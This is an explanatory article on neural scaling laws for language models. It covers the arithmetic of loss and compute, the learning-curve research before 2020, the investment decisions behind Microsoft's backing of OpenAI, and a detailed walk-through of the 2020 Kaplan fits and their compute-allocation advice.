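# Neural scaling laws as a case for investment: the 2020 fits, the 2022 Chinchilla revision and what followed

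## What a scaling law says and how to read one

A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. The best-known examples concern language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published curves that held across many orders of magnitude and made the results of very large training runs look predictable. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, showed that the advice drawn from those curves on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data had been wrong. Following either study requires a few definitions and some arithmetic with small exponents, whose effects are hard to judge by intuition.

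### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model takes in the preceding tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

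The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The error is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.30 if it was one in ten. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Researchers usually measure loss on text held back from training, so that memorising the training text does not help.

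Some papers give perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, meaning that on average the model is as unsure as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. Laboratories still watch this number. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a leader of the 2020 study who is now at the AI company Anthropic, replied in December with Anthropic's measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss and perplexity both depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so neither is directly comparable between models with different vocabularies.

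Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training consists of changing them, a little at a time, so that the loss falls. Their count, N, is the model's size. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, N is roughly 12 × layers × width², where the width is the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token inside the model. The number of tokens the model processes in training is D. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a simple rule connects it to the other two:

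C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

A small model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million, parameters. Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, which is 131 billion tokens. Their dataset held only about 23 billion tokens, so a run of that length repeated the same text several times. Later training runs usually use each token once. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training the small model takes 6 × 85 million × 131 billion, or 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, is more convenient for large runs. It is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second,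 or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The small model takes 0.77 petaflop/s-days, or about eighteen and a half hours on such a machine.

The rule is approximate because it omits some computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. For this model and passages of 1,024 tokens, including that computation would add about 11% to the estimate. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded from N the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. In this model, those tables hold another 39 million parameters, which would increase N by nearly half, but in a very large model their share is negligible.

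### Reading a power law

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. For loss and compute the simplest form is L = k/Cᵅ, where k is a constant and the exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log k − α log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. So on log-log axes, where each equal step stands for multiplication by ten, a power law is a straight line, and anyone with a ruler can extend it.

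For language models the exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.05 for efficiently allocated compute. Ten to the power −0.05 is 0.89, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Doubling the compute lowers it by 3.4%. Halving the loss requires increasing compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million.

The returns look worse when measured in money. Suppose that one unit of spending achieves a loss of 3.00 nats. Spending nine more units lowers it to 2.67, an 11% reduction. The next 0.29 nats cost another ninety units, and the 0.26 after that cost nine hundred. A straight line on log-log axes therefore represents steeply diminishing returns, even though it can look like steady progress. The fall from 3.00 to 2.67 lowers perplexity from 20 to 14.5, but we can't tell from the formula how much a customer would pay for that improvement.

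### The floor under the curve

Text is partly unpredictable. After the words "my favourite colour is", no model of any size can be sure of the next one. Some of the loss is therefore irreducible, and a fuller formula adds it as a floor, E:

L = E + k/Cᵅ

Only the second term, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew their lines therefore had to level off, but they saw no sign of this in their measurements and fitted lines without a term for the irreducible loss.

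Two loss curves, invented for illustration, both start at 3.00 nats. The first has no floor and falls with an exponent of 0.05. The second has a floor of 1.7 nats, and the reducible part, the other 1.3 nats, falls with an exponent of 0.15.

| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Loss with no floor (nats) | Loss with a floor of 1.7 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.62 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.35 |
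| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 2.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

At each step up to a thousandfold increase in compute, the two curves lie within about 0.05 nats of each other. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so a few rough measurements might not distinguish the curves, though careful ones could. At a million times the compute, the gap is 0.36 nats, about as much as the gain from the first tenfold increase.

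The floor also changes what an exponent means. On the first curve, halving the loss takes a million times the compute. On the second, the loss can never halve, because 1.5 lies below the floor, but halving the reducible part takes only about a hundred times the compute. It is hard to interpret an exponent without knowing whether the fit included a floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving the floor out of a fit can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. They also point out that a power law with a floor is a straight line on log-log axes only after one subtracts the floor, E, from the loss. Researchers have to estimate E in the same fit as the exponent, and within the range of the data a higher floor with a steeper fall can look much like a lower floor with a gentler one.

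### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose how to divide it between model size and training data. If C = 6ND and C is fixed, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can train on. The 0.77 petaflop/s-days used for the small model above could also train a model with 850 million parameters on 13 billion tokens, or one with 8.5 million parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens.

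Training a tiny model on a lot of text wastes money, and so does training a big model on very little. The tiny model soon runs out of capacity, so more text hardly helps it, while the big one has too little text to fill its capacity. In the theory described in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), the loss plateaus if either parameters or data stay fixed while the other grows, and growing both together avoids this bottleneck.

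The DeepMind group, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the trade-off as a formula with a separate penalty for each shortage:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is again the floor. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. A, B, α and β are constants to fit, and this α applies to model size, so it differs from the exponent for compute. With a fixed compute budget, a larger N reduces the second term but increases the third, because D must fall. A plot of loss against model size therefore forms a valley. Hoffmann and colleagues found such a valley at each of the nine budgets they tested this way.

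The compute-optimal allocation is the split between parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget. A model with too many parameters and too few tokens for its budget is undertrained. It may still be better than any earlier model, but the same budget could have produced a better one. This mistake is hard to notice because a developer who trains only undertrained models will still see each larger one improve on the last.

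For a fixed compute budget C, loss is lowest when adding 1% to the parameters reduces the second term by as much as the matching 1% cut in tokens increases the third, so αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of the budget, and a hundred times the compute should go into a model ten times larger trained on ten times as many tokens. If α is smaller than β, the loss due to limited model size falls more slowly than the loss due to limited data, and most of any added compute should go into a larger model. The 2020 and 2022 studies gave different estimates of this split.

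The term "compute-optimal" takes into account only the compute used in training. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects many users may have good reason to train one on much more data than the compute-optimal amount.

### What the curve offers to whoever pays

Hoffmann and colleagues observe that developers of the largest language models usually know their budget in advance (so many chips for so many weeks) and can typically afford to train such a model only once, so they can't try several versions and keep the best. They have to choose N and D, and decide whether to pay for the run, using only evidence from smaller runs.

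A scaling law uses small training runs to forecast the result of a much larger one. The developer trains a series of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, records the loss of each, and fits a curve to the results. Extrapolating the curve gives the expected loss, and the best split between model size and text, for a budget far larger than any in the series. The commercial value lies in this extrapolation. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) calls scaling laws useful for "derisking expensive training runs". The AI researcher Sam Bowman, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in a 2023 blog post, called such predictability "a powerful tool for driving investment".

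A small error in the fitted exponent can cause a large error in a compute budget when the curve is extrapolated. Suppose the true exponent is 0.06, the fit gives 0.05, and the loss has no floor. A planner who wants the loss that the fitted curve predicts for a thousandfold increase in compute would budget about three times too much, since a 316-fold increase would be enough. If the true exponent were 0.05 and the fit gave 0.06, the budget would be too small by a similar factor. The fit also depends on researchers' choices. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), warns that the form of the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change the resulting law, and with it a study's conclusions.

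A good theory of why loss follows a power law would help us judge how far to trust the line. There are several candidates, and none is settled. A popular one traces the pattern to power laws already present in language, such as the fall in word frequency from common words to rare ones. But Barkeshli and colleagues got power-law loss curves from models trained on random walks through a network, and that data contained no power law. Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, looks for the cause inside the model, which has to represent many more features than its width has room for, so the features interfere with one another. Kaplan and colleagues admitted in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that without one it was difficult to say when to trust them.

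## Belief in scale before 2020, and the money already committed

Since at least 2001, researchers had been publishing curves that showed a model's error falling smoothly as its training grew. By the time OpenAI published its own in January 2020, Microsoft had already agreed to invest a billion dollars in the company.

### Learning curves from 2001 to 2019

At the start of the century, most researchers still tested their language software on a million words of text or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used far more. The software's task was to pick the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". Any well-edited text supplies the correct answers, so the training data cost nothing to label.

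They gave the details in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*. They trained five learning methods, four of them on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. Accuracy kept rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best trained on one million. One very simple method, which only counted neighbouring words, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so small tests could be misleading about which method would do best with more text. They noted that a curve that stopped at a million words might have persuaded people that more text would bring only minor gains.

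Banko and Brill suggested that the field put more effort into enlarging its training sets and less into comparing methods on small ones. But more text would not have fixed every mistake. They attributed 42% of the mistakes that one method still made after a billion words to contexts that were ambiguous given the few clues it used. A reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words were not enough to estimate reliably how often some words occur.

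Sixteen years later, a group at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured such curves much more systematically. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used roughly 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. For each task, the group cut the training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last. They searched for the model size and settings that worked best on each portion, then plotted the lowest error against the amount of data. Once the models had enough data to do better than guessing, the error followed a power law in every domain.

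| Task | Exponent for data | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and nobody could explain why the measured ones were so much smaller. Changing the model's design or the training method lowered the error at every dataset size but hardly changed the exponent. When the exponent is small, matching even a modest reduction in error takes much more data. In the character-prediction test, a different training method lowered the error by about 5%. At an exponent of 0.094, getting the same improvement from data alone would take about 1.7 times as much text.

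Hestness and colleagues also measured how fast model size should grow with data. For predicting words, the best size rose roughly as the 0.69 power of the amount of data, so ten times the text called for a model about five times larger. If each run used its text once, following this rule would mean putting more of any added compute into text than into model size, the reverse of what the 2020 study later recommended. But the Baidu group looked for the model that did best on a fixed amount of data and did not count the compute used, so the two rules apply to different problems.

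Their argument for scale already resembled a case for investment. They wrote that advances in model design "often depend on unreliable epiphany", while larger datasets and more computation offered a "lower-risk complement". They proposed using the curves to work out how much data and compute a given accuracy would require, and so what it would cost.

The Baidu curves lacked a single formula for data and model size together. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, by Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, supplied one in September 2019. Its core is the same three-term formula, in different notation, that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. An outer function handles models that do no better than chance because they are too small or have too little data.

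They tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets, with 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size for each. They then fit it using only models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on up to an eighth of the data, and predicted the error of all the larger combinations. On the text dataset WikiText-103, the predictions were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. For a fixed number of passes through the data, the largest run they predicted took 128 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit.

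Rosenfeld and colleagues also derived the condition for compute-optimal allocation given in section 1, so the method for dividing a budget was in print four months before OpenAI's paper. But they offered it as one example of the formula's uses, and their largest language model had only 41 million parameters and was trained on only 100 million words. Jonathan Rosenfeld wrote in his thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), that OpenAI had since presented very similar results for language models at a much larger scale.

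### Why the curves moved so little money

None of these papers led to spending anything like that of the 2020s. The reasons have to be inferred, but the papers suggest several.

Labelled data was expensive. Banko and Brill calculated that having people check the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would cost $15 million in labour, which they considered infeasible, though they hoped better tools could greatly reduce the cost. Training a model to predict the next token avoids this cost because the correct token is already in the text, but in 2001 it was not obvious that such a narrow task would lead to anything people would pay for.

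Language also looked like a poor investment in 2017. Judging by the Baidu exponents, images and speech were better choices, because ten times the data halved the error. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. Hardware was another obstacle, since the largest models often ran out of GPU memory and the longest runs took six weeks.

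The 2019 formula came from small tests, so using it to plan a model with billions of parameters would have meant trusting it far beyond the sizes tested. It also came too late to influence the first big deal, which Microsoft and OpenAI had announced in July 2019.

### Conviction without a fit

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and its leaders did not initially make hardware their priority. In February 2016 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, then its co-chair, that the field lacked key ideas. He thought big computer clusters were well worth having, but wrote that "they play a less important role". By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, writing that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly." OpenAI (2024) selected and published these emails to support its side of Musk's lawsuit, but the change in his view is still fairly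 clear.

In between, engineers had learned to combine hundreds of chips on a single experiment, and OpenAI's attempt to master the video game Dota 2 was using far more compute than OpenAI had expected. In another post about the dispute, OpenAI recalled that in early 2017 it began calculating how much compute artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might need. It concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year.

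In a July 2017 email, Sutskever proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year in hardware and running costs. He thought that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. His evidence was that neural networks were an old idea that had needed modern chips to work, and that breakthroughs had tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He still listed several key ideas as missing, and expected researchers to find them once they had machines fast enough to try things out. He was arguing that more hardware would lead to new ideas, not forecasting what a larger version of an existing model would do. He did forecast in the same email that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, which turned out to be wrong.

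OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made the case for scale publicly. Its fitted curve showed the compute used in the largest training runs doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, which measures how much developers were willing and able to spend. The post had only one sentence on how compute affects performance, saying that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", and it gave no exponent for that relationship.

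The largest runs of the time used hardware that cost a few million dollars. Within two months of *AI and compute*, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable. As a rough illustration, suppose the hardware for the biggest run cost $5 million in 2018, compute grew tenfold a year, and the price of a given amount of computing power halved every two years. By 2022 the hardware for one run would cost $12.5 billion. Whether that would be worth paying depends on the return, which *AI and compute* did not address.

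The best-known statement of the belief came the following spring from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which were later overtaken by programs that relied on search or learning on a massive scale. Within a week the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019).

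In his essay, Sutton recommends a choice of method, though people often read it as an argument for spending. He bases his argument on the falling price of computation, which in time makes far more of it available to everyone. A laboratory could accept this argument and still wait for prices to fall. To justify buying ten times the compute today, it would need to know how much better the result would be, and the essay has no numbers for estimating that.

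Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since described the early years in much the same way. Altman told the podcast 20VC that it was clear bigger was better, but "we didn't know how predictably it got better with scale". In the same interview Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled systems that improved with scale "at first kind of unpredictably and then more predictably". In Sequoia's recorded conversation *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), Altman said that in 2016 the laboratory had strong conviction but no real plan of action, and that large language models were still a long way off. Both men are recalling a bet that succeeded, so they probably make the conviction look steadier than it was. But admitting that they didn't know how predictable the gains would be does not flatter them, and it agrees with the 2017 emails. It is also in tension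 with Altman's complaint, in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, that researchers were too confident about what scaling could not do, since OpenAI had no curve of its own to show them in its early years.

### What Microsoft thought it was buying

Microsoft had at first turned down a much bigger role. In August 2017 its cloud executives rejected OpenAI's request for computing power for the Dota project as far too expensive, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. In January 2018 the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. According to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026), the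 executives stayed interested partly because they wanted to keep OpenAI away from Amazon.

In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email of 12 June 2019 to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates, Scott (2019) admitted he had been "highly dismissive" of AI laboratories while they competed at games. He changed his mind after Google used the infrastructure it had built for such work to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Although Microsoft had the design of one of them, the 340-million-parameter BERT-large, it needed about six months to train its own version because its systems were inadequate. Meanwhile, BERT-like models had raised Google Search's score by ten percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked. Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

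Nadella forwarded the email the same day to the finance chief, Amy Hood, calling it a good explanation of "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024), in Fortune, credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. Scott's argument emphasizes scale, but as something a rival could do and Microsoft could not. The readable parts of the email contain no estimate of how much better a model ten or a hundred times larger would be.

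In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under its non-profit so that it could take investors' money while limiting their returns. In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion, in exchange for a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. The initial $1 billion was more than fifty times what Sutskever had wanted to spend on hardware in the year from July 2017.

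The executives viewed the deal differently. According to GeekWire, Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Hood thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing than from its capped share of the profits. Nadella testified years later that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. This judgement was the closest any of them came to a technical forecast, but it included no prediction of what a given amount of compute would achieve.

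### The order of events

| Date | Research and argument | Money |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | | Sutskever proposes spending up to $18 million in a year on compute |
| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues publish power laws for four domains | |
| January 2018 | | Microsoft executives resist a larger deal with OpenAI |
| May 2018 | OpenAI publishes the trend in training compute | |
| March 2019 | Sutton publishes *The Bitter Lesson* | OpenAI sets up its capped-profit company |
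| June 2019 | | Scott sends the email to Nadella and Gates |
| July 2019 | | Microsoft and OpenAI announce the $1 billion investment |
| September 2019 | Rosenfeld and colleagues fit error to model and data size together | |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish the OpenAI scaling laws | |

OpenAI's published scaling law can't have been the reason for Microsoft's first billion dollars, because it came out six months after the deal. Unpublished results may have contributed. The 2020 paper drew on many training runs, and OpenAI had probably done some of them by mid-2019, so it could have shown Microsoft early curves. No such results appear in the readable parts of Scott's email or in the testimony GeekWire reports, but much of the email is still redacted.

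## The 2020 fits and the advice they gave on spending compute

On 23 January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling exponents, which OpenAI's earlier case for scale had lacked. With them, a laboratory could estimate how much a given increase in compute would lower a language model's loss, and how much of that increase to use for a bigger model.

### The training runs

The group trained its models on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least a few upvotes. It held 20.3 million documents, and the group set aside 660 million of its 23 billion tokens for testing. The models were transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full collection. Shallow and deep models seemed to follow separate trends when the group included the token and position embedding tables in the parameter counts,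 but nearly all the models fell on one line when it left them out.

Most runs lasted 250,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell gradually to zero. A run of this length takes about 14 petaflop/s-days for the largest model. To learn how loss depends on the length of training, the group used the loss at every step after step 3,000 of these long runs, instead of training a new model for each length.

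### Three power laws

Each of the three laws covers a case where one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. For model size, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on the whole dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For data, they trained one model of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the text, and stopped each run when the loss on the test text no longer improved. For compute, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached at each budget. The fits were:

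L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days

| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training text | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning, but they make it possible to forecast a model's loss. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and plenty of text should reach 2.30 nats, a perplexity of 10. A model ten times larger should reach 1.93 nats, a perplexity of about 7.

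The compute exponent needed a correction for batch size. A batch is the set of tokens a model processes between updates to its parameters. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond the critical batch size they mostly waste compute. The critical size grows as the loss falls, so a fixed batch of 524,288 tokens is too big early in a run and too small later. The raw measurements gave an exponent of 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches, which lowered the exponent to 0.050, and they recommended this figure for forecasts. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the raw exponent predicts a 33% fall in loss and the corrected one a 29% fall.

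The fits covered about eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only two to three in data, so the data law was tested over the narrowest range. A power law matched the points clearly better than a logarithm. The group left one-layer models out of the fits because the step from one layer to two caused a visible bump. It also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text outside their training data. Loss on these texts fell as the models grew, staying above the loss on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount, so the trend also held beyond the pages Reddit users liked.

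### How much the model's shape matters

With the number of parameters fixed, the loss hardly depended on the model's shape. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. This simplified the case for spending, because a buyer of compute did not first have to find the perfect design.

Still, a 3% difference in loss matters, because at an exponent of 0.050, lowering the loss that much through compute alone takes about 1.8 times as much compute. Later work on small models also found that the best ratio of width to depth changes with size. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the parameter count, whereas under the 2020 advice to keep the ratio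 fixed, it would grow only as the 0.33 power. Over their range of sizes, the first rate makes the model about ten times deeper and the second makes it between five and six times deeper. It is unknown whether the same holds at billions of parameters.

The 2020 finding also applied only to transformers. Kaplan and colleagues compared them with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a passage one token at a time. The LSTMs matched transformers on the first tokens but fell behind on later ones.

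### Two joint formulas

A developer has to choose model size and data together, so the group fitted a formula for both:

L(N,D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The second term vanishes when the text is unlimited, which leaves the law for model size, and the first vanishes when the model is enormous, which leaves the data law. The constants differ a little from those above because this fit used all the runs at once. Kaplan and colleagues said that part of their reasoning for the formula was speculative, but the formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text lasted only 40 training steps.

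Its main use was to predict overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text. The penalty depends on the ratio N^0.74/D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much text to avoid it. A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, and it may train on the same tokens many times.

In this formula, extra text lowers the loss of a large model more than that of a small one. The 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has separate terms for size and data, so it leaves out this interaction. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues found the interaction throughout 404 training runs. Adding an outer exponent to the 2022 formula, as in the 2020 one, cut the errors in most of their extrapolations by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*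 (2026) reports that the original 2020 formula, when fitted only to models with the same number of tokens per parameter, accounted for about 50% of the variation in loss at other ratios, compared with 78% for the 2022 formula. The interaction seems to be real, but the 2020 formula does not describe it very well.

The allocation advice came from a second joint formula, for model size and training time:

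L(N,S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of steps, adjusted to what a run with very large batches would need. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on indefinitely. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. Its constants hardly depend on model size, so one can roughly forecast the rest of a run from its early part.

The advice to build bigger models already follows from these numbers. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 21,000 steps, the size term is 2.28 nats and the steps term is 0.17. Training for ten times as many steps would cut the steps term to 0.03, lowering the loss by 0.14 nats. Using ten times as many parameters for the original 21,000 steps would cut the size term to 1.91, lowering the loss by 0.37 nats. With the batch size unchanged, both options use ten times the compute.

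### Deriving the split

The number of training tokens is the batch size, B, times the number of steps, S, so C = 6NBS. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when the gain from 1% more parameters equals the harm from 1% fewer steps:

0.077 × (size term) = 0.76 × (steps term)

At the best split, therefore, the steps term is about a tenth of the size term, whatever the budget. Because this ratio is constant, both terms must shrink by the same percentage as the total loss, and each exponent determines the growth required. Lowering the loss by 1% requires a model about 14% larger (1% divided by 0.077, with compounding) and 1.3% more steps. The critical batch size has an exponent of 0.21, so the batch must grow by about 5%.

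Reducing the loss by 1% takes a model 1.14 times as large, 1.013 times as many training steps and a batch 1.05 times as large. Together these require 21% more compute (1.14 × 1.013 × 1.05 = 1.21), an increase this large because the compute exponent is so small. Most of the extra compute goes into the larger model, which accounts for 68% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, compared with 25% for the batch and 7% for the steps.

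Those shares come from rounded constants. Kaplan and colleagues calculated 0.71 for the model, and when they read the best sizes directly from their training runs they got 0.73, with 0.24 for the batch and 0.03 for the steps. Tokens are batch times steps, so the last two add up to 0.27:

N grows as C^0.73, and D grows as C^0.27

The 0.73 was too high, largely because the study used small models and left the token tables out of N, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) later showed. In 2020, though, this was the advice:

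| Increase in compute | Growth of the model | Growth of training tokens | Growth in the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.07 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 1.15 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 24,000 times | 42 times | 1.5 times |

The paper also gave starting points. At one petaflop/s-day the best model has 1.3 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens, or about 15 tokens per parameter. At 1,000 petaflop/s-days it has about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter. (These budgets assume very small batches. Training at the critical batch size takes twice the compute.)

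The last column of the table was encouraging for anyone planning a large run, because training steps must happen one after another but many chips can share the work within each step. If a thousand times the compute needs only 1.2 times as many steps, a laboratory that can afford enough chips and split a large model across them may be able to train it in a reasonable time.

### "Convergence is inefficient"

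Before 2020, researchers typically trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that this wastes compute; in their words, "convergence is inefficient". Under their formula, the way to reach a given loss with the least compute is to train a larger model and stop when its loss is about 10% above where it would level off.

Kaplan and colleagues compared this efficient run with one that continues until the loss is within 2% of its final value. For the same loss, the efficient run uses a model 2.7 times larger, makes 7.7 times fewer updates and needs 65% less compute. A laboratory that trained in the usual way could have had the same result for about a third of the price. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which they mentioned as a reason to choose a smaller one.

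The exact model size did not matter much. If their formula was right, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most 20% more compute. An error in the formula's exponent would be more serious.

In their discussion, the group wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," even though in the three power laws ten times the text lowers the loss more than ten times the parameters does. The two are compatible because the data law is about how much distinct text a model has to learn from, with as many passes over it as it needs, while the allocation rule is about how much text to process when there is plenty. Kaplan and colleagues found that large models learn more from each token. A very large model needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest to reach the same loss. Since each token takes compute to process, it makes sense to enlarge the model first.

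That reasoning can't go on working forever, since no model can get more out of a text than the text contains.

### Where the equations contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations ran into this limit. The data law gives the lowest loss any model can reach with D tokens. Under the allocation rule, D grows only as C^0.27, so this lowest possible loss falls as C^−0.026 (0.095 × 0.27). But under the compute law, loss falls about twice as steeply, as C^−0.050. On log-log axes, the two laws are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross.

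| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Recommended parameters | Recommended tokens | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss possible with that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The last row is impossible because a model would have to reach a loss of 1.33 nats using text from which no model can get below 1.49. At least one of the laws must therefore fail at or before the crossing.

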